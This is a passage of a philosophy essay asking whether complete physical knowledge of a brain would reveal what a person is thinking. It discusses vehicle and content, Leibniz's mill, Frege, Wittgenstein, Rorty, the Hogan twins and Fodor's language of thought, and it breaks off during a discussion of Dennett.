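# Would seeing inside a mind show what it is thinking?

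## What the observer sees and what she would need to know

Would complete physical knowledge of a thinker amount to knowledge of her thoughts? This question belongs to the philosophy of mind, which studies what minds are and how they relate to bodies. It is at least three centuries old, and it has recently become practical too, since neuroscientists now reconstruct sentences from brain recordings and engineers can inspect every number inside a trained neural network. It combines several questions, and two quick answers go wrong by treating them as one. One is that a thought is something in the brain, so anyone who saw the whole brain would see the thought. The other is that examining nerve cells could never show what somebody has in mind.

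Suppose Ana is standing in her kitchen and thinks that there is water in the kettle. An observer has a complete record of Ana's brain during the few seconds of that thought, including where every cell is, which cells fire and when, and which chemicals cross the gaps between them. The record is written only in terms of physics and chemistry. It has no entries like "here she thinks of water", because that would give the observer the answer. The question is whether the observer knows, or could work out, that Ana is thinking about water in a kettle rather than about tea, her mother, or nothing much.

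### Vehicle and content

If Ana writes "There is water in the kettle" on a slip of paper, the ink has a colour, a weight and a chemical make-up. What the sentence says has none of these, but it is true or false depending on what is in the kettle. Philosophers call the thing that carries a meaning the vehicle, and the meaning the content. The two can vary independently. Ana could write the same content in pencil, in Braille or in Portuguese, and a chemist would find very little in common among the slips. The same marks can also carry different contents. The letters "gift", for example, mean a present in English and poison in German. A chemist who could not read any language might therefore analyse the ink completely without learning anything about the kettle.

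The vehicle in Ana's head is presumably some pattern of neural firing, and its content is that there is water in the kettle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out that the word "belief" can denote either a person's state or the content of that state. "Thought" is ambiguous in the same way, so someone who claims to have seen a thought on a scan may have seen only a vehicle.

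The comparison with ink illustrates the difference between vehicle and content, but it doesn't show how a brain state gets its content. Ink means something because people use it to mean something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the common view that words and pictures seem to get their subject matter from the minds that produce them. Ana's brain state can hardly get its content that way, because somebody would have to read it, and then the reader's own thoughts would need to get their content from somewhere.

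The property of being about something, which Ana's thought has and the kettle lacks, is called intentionality. An intention to make tea has it, but so does a fear of wasps or a memory of last summer. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, was puzzled by this odd relation. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists, yet plenty of people admire Sherlock Holmes, who doesn't exist. If the kettle is empty, Ana still thinks that there is water in it, and an observer looking for a physical link between her brain state and the water in the kettle would find no water there.

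Ana might also hope that there is water in the kettle, or doubt it, or suppose it. These are propositional attitudes, which we report with a verb that gives the attitude and a "that"-clause that gives the content. The observer has to find out both, and finding the object that the thought concerns is not enough to settle the content. In an example that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, the ancient Greeks believed that Hesperus rose in the evening and that Phosphorus did not, without realising that both were Venus. Similarly, if Ana never learned any chemistry, she can think that there is water in the kettle without thinking that there is H2O in it, so an observer who correctly traced her thought to H2O would still not know its full content.

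Ana's thought is occurrent, meaning that it is happening now. She also believes, even when asleep, that kettles hold water, though perhaps no event in a few seconds' record corresponds to that belief. Thoughts and beliefs are different from qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Philosophers disagree about whether thinking about water has a feel of its own.

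### Three questions in one

"Would the record show what Ana is thinking?" can be a question about determination, derivation or recognition. Determination holds if the physical facts fix the content, so that nobody could match Ana in all of those facts and be thinking something else. Derivation is possible if an ideal reasoner, with unlimited memory and patience and no lapses of logic, could work out the content from the physical facts alone. Recognition, which people often have in mind, means that an observer would simply see what the thought was, as a literate person sees what a sentence says. Recognition depends heavily on who is looking and what she has practised, while determination would hold or fail even if there were no observers.

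A cipher shows how letters can determine a message that a reader cannot derive from them. Ana's family leave each other notes on the kettle, always replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. This morning's note reads DPME, which means COLD. Given the family's habit, the letters determine the message, because any two of their notes with the same letters mean the same thing. But a perfect reasoner who has never met the family could not derive the message from the note alone. Even if she guessed that the cipher was a simple shift and tried all twenty-five shifts, she would find that moving every letter back by one gives COLD and moving every letter forward by two gives FROG. Nothing in the four letters favours either. Her intelligence would not help, because the family's rule is not in the note and does not follow from anything in it.

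Once she knows the rule, she can work out the message immediately, but she can't yet read it on sight. That comes later, perhaps after a month of reading notes at breakfast. Someone can also learn to read the notes without ever using the rule. A child in the family may read DPME as "cold" at a glance, from long exposure, and be unable to state the rule.

The cipher example may not carry over to brains, because the reasoner lacks only an ordinary fact about what some people do, namely the family's habit, and could read the note if she knew it. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether the rule linking brain states to contents is also a further physical fact that an observer could look up, or a principle that no quantity of physical facts implies. A longer note would help the reasoner too, since only one shift is likely to give good English for several sentences together.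 But she would then be relying on her knowledge of English and on the assumption that the family writes it, neither of which she got from the letters.

The cipher establishes a modest point. It is one claim that the facts fix the answer, another that someone could work it out from the facts, and a third that someone would see it by looking. The cipher also shows that the reasoner's failure was no evidence that the note had no message.

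### The brain-only observer and the fully informed observer

A complaint like the one about the missing habit applies to Ana's case. The observer with the brain record is a brain-only observer, who knows every physical fact inside Ana's head and nothing outside it, where the kettle is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a central part of the mystery of intentionality: beliefs seem to be what the philosopher John Perry calls "local mental phenomena", states internal to the person who has them, yet a belief about a particular thing also seems to require a relation between the believer and that thing, however far away it is. If content does depend partly on surroundings and history, as many philosophers now think, then the brain-only observer is like the stranger with the note. She may fail because she lacks evidence, and that wouldn't show that minds are mysterious.

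A fully informed observer also knows every physical fact about Ana's behaviour, surroundings and past. She knows about the movement of Ana's arm towards the tap ten minutes ago, the light that reached Ana's eyes from the kettle, and the years in which Ana's parents taught her to talk. She knows Ana's words only as pressure waves in the air, and has to work out what they mean. If she still cannot work out the content of Ana's thoughts, the reason must be something other than a missing physical fact.

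Arguments about mind-reading often conflate the brain-only observer with the fully informed one. A proof that no brain scan could settle what Ana is thinking would not rule out that the fully informed observer could settle it. We usually find out what people think quite easily by listening to them and watching what they do, but the brain-only observer can do neither.

### Leibniz's mill

The best-known early statement of the problem is section 17 of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Monadology*, a short summary of his metaphysics that he began in the summer of 1714. The work was first printed in 1720, in German, four years after his death. Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor finds parts that push on one another and, in Donald Rutherford's 1997 revision of the English translation,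 "never anything by which to explain a perception". Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, meaning a thing without parts, and so cannot belong to a machine.

Three sections before this argument, Leibniz defines perception as a state that represents a multitude in a unity. He distinguishes it from consciousness and thinks we have many perceptions we are not aware of. Tim Crane, in *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, argues that "thought" or "intentionality" would now be less misleading than "perception". On that reading, which the text supports well, the visitor to the mill is looking for much the same thing as Ana's observer. Several philosophers have instead taken the argument to be about qualia, as a reader today may.

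An earlier version of the argument, in a 1702 draft of a letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, brings the two even closer. *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* (Stewart Duncan, 2012) examines the draft at length. In it, Leibniz grants the observer "eyes as penetrating as you like", good enough to see the smallest parts of bodies. He thinks she would no more find the origin of perception there than in a watch, where all the parts are already in plain view. So his argument doesn't depend on the machine's size or on the observer missing some detail.

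In the terms of the cipher, Leibniz starts from a failure of recognition, treats it as a failure of explanation (which is similar to derivation), and draws a conclusion about what a machine can be. Scholars disagree about how he thought each step was supported. In *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, Paul Lodge (2014) finds two arguments in the texts that mention the mill. The first is that perception requires a genuine unity, and a machine is always a collection of parts. The second is that perceiving is an activity, and matter as Leibniz's opponents conceived it is purely passive, so no arrangement of it could become active. Both arguments give Leibniz a reason for his conclusion, but they give no reason to someone who doesn't already share his view of substances, as Duncan observes of the argument from unity.

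Duncan therefore thinks that Leibniz uses the mill for a different purpose in the *Monadology*, to persuade people who reject that metaphysics. They are to look at the wheels, agree that they cannot conceive how such things could add up to a perception, and infer that in the natural order they do not. Leibniz could draw this inference because he held that God would not create a world with brute, inexplicable connections, but without that premise it is shaky. Leibniz himself wrote in 1702, in a passage that Lodge quotes against this reading, that being unable to conceive a thing proves nothing unless one also shows where it conflicts with reason. The same form of argument also led him astray about gravity. In the *New Essays*, his reply to John Locke, he argues a few lines before the mill that matter cannot naturally attract other matter in the way Newton's theory required, because nobody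 could conceive a mechanical explanation of it. Newton was much nearer the truth. Duncan cautions that this argument failed because Leibniz would accept only explanations in terms of pushing, and that a wider choice of physical forces might make thought no easier to explain. Even so, the mistake is a reason to be wary of judgements about what could never be explained.

The usual reply to Leibniz is that his visitor is looking in the wrong way. In John Searle's version, which Crane reports, someone small enough to walk around inside a molecule of H2O would find nothing there to explain the wetness of water, even though the molecular structure does explain it. Likewise, a visitor who examined the wheels inside a tower clock one at a time would never find the telling of the time, and inside a computer adding up a shopping bill she would see switches opening and closing but no sums. To find out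 what either machine was doing, she would have to follow how the parts act on each other and what the whole does as a result. If thinking is a mechanical process, she should expect to see parts that push on one another, so seeing them cannot be evidence against mechanism. Crane says that Leibniz's argument, read as an attack on mechanism, looks as question-begging as it could be.

I think it is fair to say that this disposes of the step from "the visitor sees no perception" to "there is none".

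The question remains what a better-placed visitor would find. A chemist can show how molecules that are not themselves wet cling and slide to form a wet liquid. Anyone who traces a clock's gears can work out that the hour hand goes round twice a day, but not why its position means four o'clock. It means that because people made the dial and read it. Similarly, the computer's switching may follow the pattern of addition, but the numbers are prices because of what the shop does with them. In both machines, the part that most resembles content comes from people who already have thoughts about hours and prices. Ana's brain has no such outside user to give its activity meaning.

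Finding a picture in the brain would not be enough either. In the draft to Bayle, as Duncan sets it out, Leibniz remarks that nothing visible comes nearer to thought than an image in a mirror, that traces in the brain could be no more accurate than that, and that the accuracy of the image does not make the mirror perceive anything. One can accept this without accepting that perceivers have no parts. Suppose the observer finds a pattern of activity in Ana's brain shaped like the kettle. Resemblance alone does not determine what the pattern is about. In an example of Wittgenstein's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a picture of a man walking up a hill equally resembles a man walking backwards down it, but a thought of one is not a thought of the other. The pattern in Ana's brain would resemble every kettle of that shape, and it would not show whether she believed the kettle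 was full, wished it were, or was only looking at it. Someone who answers Leibniz by telling the visitor to look at the whole machine still has to explain what makes a pattern of activity a thought that there is water in the kettle, when nobody is there to read it that way.

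## Whether a thought is a private object

A thought can be called "private" in several senses, and even a very good brain scanner is not relevant to all of them. Ana knows that she is thinking about the kettle without examining her brain, and if somebody asks, she can usually answer at once. People may therefore picture her thought as an object that only she can observe, while everyone else can observe only her brain. If that picture is right, complete knowledge of her brain will always leave something out.

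Calling Ana's thought private can mean that only she can have it, which is a claim about ownership. It can also mean that only she can know what she is thinking, which is a claim of exclusive knowledge. Or it can mean that she has special access to her thought, in that other people may also know what she is thinking, but only she knows it without needing evidence.

Suppose a scanner could display, in plain English and without error, whatever Ana is thinking. The thought would still be hers, because the operator would know about it without having it, as a dentist knows about a patient's toothache. She would also still have special access to it, since the operator has to look at a screen and she doesn't. She would lose only her exclusive knowledge of the thought, which she already gives up whenever she tells someone what is on her mind. Being unable to keep a thought to herself would be a serious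 loss, but a private object was supposed to be private in a much stronger sense than being easy to keep secret.

Ana's special access to her thoughts doesn't make her sincere reports of them impossible to refute, though people often claim that it does. She also has a special way of knowing what she did yesterday, by remembering it, and she sometimes gets that wrong. A scanner might well undermine the claim that her reports can't be refuted.

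Ownership may also be less remarkable than it sounds. Márton and Tőzsér (2016), in *Physicalism and the Privacy of Conscious Experience*, separate the claim that every experience needs an owner from the claim that it can have only one. They report that Michael Tye and Ronald de Sousa answer the first claim by saying that a laugh or a walk needs an owner as much as a pain does. Other people in the room can hear Ana's laugh even though only she can laugh it.

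### Frege on ideas and thoughts

Gottlob Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), distinguishes what is private in thinking from what is not. He uses "idea" for nearly everything in a person's inner world, including sense impressions, moods, wishes and the products of imagination. Each idea must have exactly one owner. Frege imagines spotting a strawberry among its leaves while his colour-blind companion cannot find it. He asks whether the companion sees the leaf as red, the berry as green, or both in some colour Frege has never seen, and he thinks the question has no answer and is really nonsense. To compare the two impressions, someone would need to have both in a single consciousness. Even if an impression could vanish from one mind and appear in another, nothing would settle whether it was the same one.

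Frege uses "thought" to mean the content of a sentence, which is what the sentence says and what is true or false. If thoughts were ideas, he argues, there would be no Pythagorean theorem, only my Pythagorean theorem and yours, and two geometers could never contradict each other. They would be like two men quarrelling over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. Since people do disagree about the same theorem, thoughts are not ideas. Frege then places thoughts in a "third realm" of things that nobody can see or touch and that need no owner. One can accept his argument without accepting this realm, because the argument depends only on the fact that Ana's brother can deny the very thing Ana believes.

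So the ownership claim is true of Ana's thinking, which happens on a particular morning, but not of what she thinks. Frege says later in the essay that something in the thinker's consciousness must be aimed at the thought, but that this is distinct from the thought, just as somebody's idea of the star Algol is distinct from Algol. This helps the observer in one way, because the content she is looking for is not private to Ana. But she would still have to find out what the activity in Ana's head is aimed at, and Frege does not explain how the aiming works. In *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, Rousse (2015) singles out a passage as enigmatic where Frege appeals to a "non-sensible something" without which everyone would stay shut up in an inner world.

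Frege allowed one exception, for some thoughts people have about themselves. He thought that each person is presented to himself in a way that he is presented to nobody else. When Dr Lauben, Frege's example, thinks that he is wounded, he probably thinks of himself in that way, and then only he can grasp the thought. To tell others, he has to use "I" in a sense they can grasp, such as "the person now speaking to you".

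Commentators disagree about whether Frege should have said this. Skiba, in *Frege's Unthinkable Thoughts*, shows that it conflicts with Frege's view that every thought is thinkable. If we take the sense of "I" that only Lauben can grasp and the one that only his acquaintance Peter can grasp, and combine them with "is taller than", the result is a thought by Frege's rules, but only someone who was both men could think it. Skiba suggests that we can divide one thought into parts in more than one way. Lauben reaches it through "I" and Peter through "you", so they share the thought even though each man's route to it is private. If this works, we have only something like special access even to our first-person thoughts. Ana's thought about the kettle doesn't raise the problem in any case, because it isn't about her.

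### Wittgenstein's diary, his beetle and God

Frege still treated ideas as private. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether even that makes sense. Matail (2024), in *Ideas, indexicals, and the private language in Frege's philosophy*, quotes the definition from which Wittgenstein's argument starts. The words of a private language refer to what only the speaker can know, her immediate private sensations, so nobody else can understand it. Our ordinary word "pain" is not like this, since children learn it in connection with grazed knees and crying.

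Wittgenstein then imagines someone who keeps a diary of a recurring sensation and writes "S" on each day she has it. She can't define "S" in ordinary words, because other people would then understand it. She can only concentrate on the sensation and resolve to call it "S". When a later sensation strikes her as S again, she can consult her memory of the earlier one, but whether she is remembering the right sensation is itself in doubt. Wittgenstein compares this to buying a second copy of the morning paper to check that the first was accurate. He concludes that whatever seems right to her will be right, so we can't talk about "right" here at all. Since she could never use the sign wrongly, it has no meaning.

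A. J. Ayer replied that all checking has to stop somewhere. Even someone who looks up a train time in a printed timetable relies on recognising the figures, so he thought the diarist could rely on recognising S. Wittgenstein's defenders answer that Monday's act of concentration never settled what would count as the same sensation, so even a good memory would have nothing to preserve. Philosophers still dispute this, and Saul Kripke read the argument as part of a much wider problem about what it is to follow any rule. At most, Wittgenstein's argument shows that nobody can give a word its meaning by pointing inwards, which would still allow people to have sensations and hide them.

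A few sections later, Wittgenstein imagines the diarist discovering that whenever she writes "S", an instrument shows her blood pressure rising. The sign then has a use, since she can predict her blood pressure without the instrument, and it no longer seems to matter whether she has identified the sensation correctly. A brain scanner would likewise give "S" a public standard of correctness, so the language would no longer be private.

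In section 293 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might hold quite different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. If the word still has a use among these people, it cannot be to name what is in the box, since they could go on using it in the same way whatever was in there. Wittgenstein concludes that if we treat "pain" as the name of an object that only its owner can inspect, the object drops out as irrelevant. Pain plainly is relevant to what we say about pain, so he rejects the model of object and name. He is not denying that anything goes on inside us, though readers sometimes take him that way.

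In the second part of the book, Wittgenstein considers an observer who could open the boxes and see far more than a scanner. He remarks that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Suppose Ana says "Rui is late again", and she knows two Ruis, her brother and a neighbour. God might find the name in her inner speech, a flash of irritation, and perhaps a hazy image of a man in a coat, all of which would suit either Rui. She means her brother because she has been waiting for him since six, and because she would say "my brother, of course" if anyone asked. God presumably knows all this, but he wouldn't learn it by looking into her mind.

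Wittgenstein's remark is not a proof. Someone who thinks that Ana's brain contains a file on her brother, which he caused and which is active as she speaks, will say that God could have found the answer there. But the remark does challenge the picture of the mind as a locked room, in which the answer is inside and the observer cannot get in. Wittgenstein supposes that the observer can get in, and says that at least a good part of the answer is outside. If he is right, an observer who sees only the brain has a problem that no improvement in scanning would solve, but nothing so far raises a problem for the fully informed observer.

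### Seeing thoughts in what people do

Gilbert Ryle had already attacked the idea of the mind as a locked room in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he called it "the ghost in the machine". He held that we find out about ourselves much as we find out about other people, except that we each have more data about ourselves. In his view, silent thinking is often talking to oneself, which people learn to do only after they can talk aloud. It is the same kind of thing as speech, although the thinker can keep it secret.

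Ryle's account of secrecy seems right to me as far as it goes, but his account of self-knowledge is hard to believe. Ana does not infer that she is thinking about water from noticing herself reach for the tap. Ryle kept returning to the problem of thinking that doesn't show, and in later essays he asked repeatedly what Rodin's *Thinker* is doing.

Alva Noë made a related argument in 2012 on the NPR blog 13.7, after researchers at Berkeley had used activity in the auditory cortex to work out which words people were hearing. Many readers feared that such machines would break into their thoughts. Noë thought the fear was misguided, because a person's mind is already "an open book" that others read in her face, her posture and her words. In his view, the mind is the activity of a whole person in her surroundings, not something inside her, and a machine that picked out the words she was silently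 forming would help her communicate.

John McDowell had given a more careful version in 1982. He argued that when pain shows in somebody's face, we see that she is in pain, rather than inferring it from a grimace that might equally be acting. An actor can fool us, but that doesn't mean that when the pain is real, we see only what an actor would have shown us.

The obvious objection is that people conceal many thoughts and never express many others. Ana can smile at a guest while wishing that he would leave. A defender may correctly reply that she could have said so, and that such thoughts are hidden by choice or by accident. But these are exactly the thoughts that people who fear scanners worry about, and it doesn't comfort them to hear that their other thoughts were never hidden. Faces also show moods better than they show the contents of thoughts. An onlooker may see that Ana is cross,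 but he generally needs words to learn that she is cross about the kettle. Noë and McDowell do establish, however, that exclusive knowledge fails as a general truth about minds.

### Watching one's own brain

Other philosophers accepted that experiences are inner events and thought a physiologist could find them. In 1956 U. T. Place proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain. His main obstacle was an argument that Leibniz's visitor to the mill might have used. Somebody looks at a bright light, turns away and sees a green after-image. Nothing in her brain is green, so, the argument goes, the green thing must be somewhere else, in a place only she can see.

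Place used the term "phenomenological fallacy" for the mistake of supposing that when we describe how things look, we are describing the properties of objects on a sort of internal cinema screen. Someone who says an after-image is green is saying that they are having the kind of experience they normally have when a green patch of light is really there. This can be true even if nothing green exists, so we can't conclude anything from a physiologist's failure to find a green object in the brain.

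This refutes the idea of an inner cinema, but it helps less with thoughts. Place meant his theory for sensations and mental images. He accepted something close to Ryle's view of believing, understanding and intending, that they are dispositions to behave. An observer who accepts Place's diagnosis won't look for anything wet or kettle-shaped in Ana's head, but still won't know what to look for.

Herbert Feigl (1967), in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, an essay first published in 1958, begins with a doctor asking whether a patient has a pain in his chest. The doctor can test for the pain objectively, but the patient has it and can report it from direct experience. To connect these two ways of knowing, Feigl imagined an autocerebroscope, modelled on the fluoroscope, an X-ray device that let people watch their own hearts beating. Someone who is growing angry or listening to a tune watches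 a hugely magnified picture of her own nerve currents on a screen. The pattern swells as the anger or the music does. Feigl believed that she would know one process in two ways, by going through it and by evidence.

The device does not prove him right, since a dualist who believed that mind and brain always run in parallel would expect the same display. It is useful because it makes the observer and the thinker the same person. If the pattern on the screen still looks nothing like anger, the reason cannot be that the anger belongs to somebody else. The gap is between two ways of knowing, and it can exist within a single person.

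If Ana used the machine while thinking about the kettle, she might learn to recognise the flicker that goes with kettle thoughts, much as the child in her family learned to read DPME. She would translate the flicker herself, using what she already knew she was thinking. Another observer could then use her translations if the patterns stayed the same from day to day.

### When the thinker and the machine disagree

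What a screen shows of a person's brain might conflict with what that person reports feeling. J. J. C. Smart, Place's chief ally, admitted that no gadget could make him withdraw the statement that he was in pain when he felt pain. Kurt Baier went further, holding that a mistake about one's own pain is inconceivable. He concluded that physiology can supply evidence about experience but can never be decisive, and that talk about experiences must therefore concern something other than brain processes.

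Richard Rorty answered with a story in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965). For many years scientists have found the same brain process in everyone who is in pain, and doctors relieve pain only by acting on the brain. One day Jones burns himself. He winces, and the encephalograph shows the usual process, but Jones thinks he feels no pain. He isn't lying, because he is watching the machine himself and is puzzled by the reading.

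Jones will begin to suspect that he doesn't know what "pain" means. He may have the sensation but call it by the wrong name, or have it but fail to recognise it. Rorty argues that nobody could tell these apart without a public test for understanding the word. If Jones fails such a test, that is enough to discount what he says, and if there is no test, nobody can rule out that he has never known what pain is. Baier's principle then says only that nobody *who knows what pain is* can be mistaken about it, which doesn't help Jones when others doubt that he knows. One case like Jones's would not overturn the science, but many might.

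Rorty then imagines children who learn the word "pain" from portable machines that murmur it in their ears whenever the right process occurs. Their society would have a standard procedure for overriding a sincere report.

The story shows convincingly that letting people have the final say about what they feel is a practice that can change. It is harder to say whether changing it would be right. If Jones really feels nothing, his neighbours are ignoring a fact about him. Rorty replies by asking what this private fact could be, beyond our present refusal to override such reports. Anyone who thinks that pain is above all a feeling will want to resist that reply.

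He also left thoughts out, explaining in a note at the start that talk about what people think raises separate problems about meaning, so he would discuss only sensations. In *Incorrigibility as the Mark of the Mental* (1970), he included thoughts. He argued that we have no accepted way of overriding sincere reports of thoughts and sensations, and that this is what sets them apart from physical events.

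Suppose Ana sincerely says she was thinking about the kettle, but the scanner indicates that she was thinking about her mother. Burns and winces give us an independent check on reports of pain. We usually have less evidence of a silent thought, but there may be some, as when Ana goes straight to the telephone and rings her mother. People also forget a thought within seconds, or use the wrong word for it. If the scanner had a long record of success, we and Ana could reasonably doubt her report on a particular occasion. But we could hardly trust the scanner over everybody all the time, because its record would depend largely on its agreement with what people said.

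### Two defences of privacy

This dependence on reports is central to Amihud Gilead's *Can Brain Imaging Breach Our Mental Privacy?* (2014). He thinks scanners can breach the privacy of the brain but never that of the mind. Even if a certain signal has appeared hundreds of times while he was thinking of a white rose, and in many other people as well, he may be thinking of something else the next time it appears, and the examiner can only find out by asking him. He argues that each mind is so individual that no specific laws could connect it to a brain. In his view, even an observer who knew everything about a person's body, behaviour and relationships would have no access to what was going on in her mind.

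He allows that his wife knows his wishes and beliefs quite well, but says she knows them only through the marks they leave on the world the two of them share. He borrows Sigmund Freud's comparison of a patient to a traveller at a train window who describes the view to somebody sitting further inside the carriage.

I don't think this argument protects as much as Gilead wants. An instrument can start from reports and still become good evidence. The makers of the first thermometers had to rely on what felt hot and cold, and people later used thermometers to correct those feelings. The white rose shows that the examiner might be wrong next time, but so might someone who asks and gets a careless answer. When the traveller at the window says that there is a church on the hill, the other passenger knows it is there without having seen it. Gilead's "access" seems to mean living through a state oneself,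 which is ownership. He even remarks early on that the content of states that are about something "should not be considered as subjective". The fact that Ana's thought is about a kettle would then be outside the part of her mind that he is defending.

Colin McGinn starts from Ana's side in *An Argument Against Materialism*. He asks why, if pain is a firing of nerve fibres, knowing our pains so well teaches us nothing about nerve fibres. The usual answer is that people knew water for thousands of years without learning that it was H2O. McGinn replies that they at least took water to be material, while introspection gives no hint that pain is.

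In a companion essay, *Explaining Mental Privacy*, he uses "privacy" to mean that nobody can perceive another person's mind with the senses. Scanners do not change this, because even if a mental state were a brain state, someone who saw it would not see it as mental. He is also unpersuaded by the claim that we see feelings in faces, because nobody supposes that we can see into the mind of a person who is lying still, asleep and dreaming.

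He finds this kind of privacy very strange. It can't have evolved to help us deceive each other, since the minds of creatures that deceive nobody are just as invisible. The explanation also can't be that minds are by nature beyond all awareness, since we are each aware of our own. He leaves open whether beings with other senses might perceive minds directly.

McGinn calls thoughts private because others cannot recognize them, but he grants that others can infer them. An observer who had never seen a thought might still work out every one of Ana's. McGinn's example of a sore foot also supports what the autocerebroscope suggested. He cannot see the pain by looking at his foot or his brain, even though the pain is his own.

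### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

None of this affects ownership, and no scanner could, but a direct connection between two brains might. Márton and Tőzsér imagine that Mary has lost the part of her brain responsible for pain in the lower back, and that surgeons route the signals from her back through the corresponding part of Juliette's brain and on to the rest of both brains. When Mary injures her back, both women feel pain, and a single physical process is responsible. They argue that if the mental depends on the physical, this is one pain with two owners, so a physicalist must give up the belief that an experience can belong to only one person. The argument requires the shared part to be the whole physical basis of the pain, so that the parts each woman has to herself contribute nothing. To support this, they point out that brain injuries often destroy some abilities and spare others, which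 suggests that it could be true but doesn't show that it is.

They point to a real case they think is similar. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, saw on brain images what he called a thalamic bridge, a strand of tissue he believes links one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex.

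Most of what philosophers cite about the girls' experience comes from a 2011 article by the journalist Susan Dominus in the *New York Times Magazine*. She watched Krista drink juice very fast through a straw, and saw Tatiana, who was not looking, put a hand to her own chest and exclaim. The family told her that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, had tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Márton and Tőzsér mention that tickling one girl makes the other laugh, and that a dummy in one girl's mouth stops the other crying. They attribute this to medical reports but cite Dominus.

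This evidence is weak because it consists of anecdotes from a loving family and a sympathetic visitor about two small children who had never been apart and could feel each other move. A proper test would show one girl pictures in random order while the other's eyes were covered and someone checked for movements and whispers, then count how often the other girl named the pictures correctly. The brain images make some exchange of signals plausible, but they don't show what either girl feels.

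William Hirstein, in *Mindmelding* (2012), argues that privacy is only a result of how brains happen to be wired. He thinks that a person's conscious states and the executive processes that use them occupy different regions of the brain. On his view, surgeons could in principle connect one person's executive processes to another's conscious states, and both people would then experience the same state. The philosopher Tom Cochrane discusses the twins in *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2021). He grants that no practical test could show directly whether they share an experience, but argues that they do, based on where the brain processes the content of an experience.

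Alternatively, one signal may reach two brains and cause two similar experiences, as one aerial can feed two televisions. If each girl's own cortex helps produce the taste of ketchup, there may well be two tastes. Everything in Dominus's report fits both descriptions.

The anecdotes are also nearly all about tastes, touches and feelings. In a later Canadian television documentary, the girls described talking to each other in their heads. That comes closer to sharing thoughts, but two sisters who have spent every minute of their lives together would be good at guessing what the other is thinking. Even if Tatiana did receive a signal from Krista's brain whenever Krista thought about juice, Tatiana would still have to interpret it as a thought about juice, and as Krista's rather than her own.

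## Whether the brain contains readable sentences

Tatiana would have little trouble interpreting the signal that reached her if it were a sentence in a language she knew. An observer could interpret Ana's thoughts just as easily if they appeared in her brain in a script the observer could learn. This is the most literal idea of mind-reading, and it has serious defenders.

### Fodor's inner language

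In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. Late medieval philosophers had held a similar view, but it played little part in theories of mind from the seventeenth century to the mid-twentieth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor argued that we had good reason to think Mentalese exists because the best psychological theories assumed it. Mentalese is different from languages like English and Portuguese. Georges Rey points out in *Language of thought* (1998) that people who say they never think in words could still have Mentalese in their brains, and so could chimpanzees.

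On this hypothesis, the brain contains physical symbols that combine by grammatical rules, and the meaning of a combination depends on what its parts mean and how they are combined. When Ana thinks that there is water in the kettle, her brain produces a symbol for water, a symbol for the kettle and something that represents the relation "in". The processes that operate on these symbols respond only to their form, as a computer's do. A machine that contains "P" and "if P then Q" can write down "Q" whatever P and Q are about. This was a large part of the theory's appeal, because it showed how parts that push on one another could carry out reasoning, which Leibniz's visitor to the mill could not conceive.

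Fodor held that believing something means standing in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence, and that hoping for it means standing in a different relation to the same sentence. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes, so that Ana believes there is water in the kettle if her "belief box" contains a sentence with that meaning. A sentence is in the box if her brain uses it in the right way, for instance as a premise in reasoning and in deciding whether to turn on the tap, so the box need not be a place in the brain.

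The best-known argument for the hypothesis starts from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Philosophers call this feature of thought systematicity. If thoughts have parts that can change places, anyone who has the parts and the rule for combining them can think both thoughts. If each thought were a separate state with no parts, the ability to think both would be a coincidence. A tourist who has memorised a phrasebook, for example, may be able to ask whether the train is late but not whether the bus is. Thoughts made of reusable parts would also explain how we can think any number of new thoughts.

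The argument gives good reason to think that thoughts have parts, but it doesn't quite show that thoughts are sentences. Maps also have parts that can be rearranged, since a map that can show a church north of a pub can also show a pub north of a church. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* lists mental maps among the problems for the view. But maps are bad at expressing "not", "if" and "unless", so Ana's thought that the kettle will boil dry unless somebody fills it looks more like a sentence than a map.

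If Fodor is right that the brain contains sentences, an observer has to find out which of the brain's many physical features are symbols, sort them into types and work out the grammar. She also has to see how the brain uses each sentence, to tell beliefs from hopes. She would then know how the sentences are built and used, but not what they mean.

### What would count as brain writing

*Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (Dennett 1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1981) describes an art critic called Sam who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know they are bad and be acting out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him into thinking they are good. He would say the same things until he died in either case, so his behaviour can't settle which is true. It is natural to suppose that the answer must be in his brain, and that a scientist could match Sam's brain states with the beliefs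 he admits to, then use those matches to read what he really thinks of the paintings.

According to Dennett, this would require the script to have a grammar, because otherwise the scientist could not use the sentences she had already matched to translate a new one. Different symbols would have to differ physically in ways a detector could pick up. The translated sentences would also have to be mostly consistent with each other and with what Sam plainly knows. If they were full of absurdities, they would be like freckles on a man's back that spelled out the Lord's Prayer, which would be astonishing but would not be a record of his beliefs.

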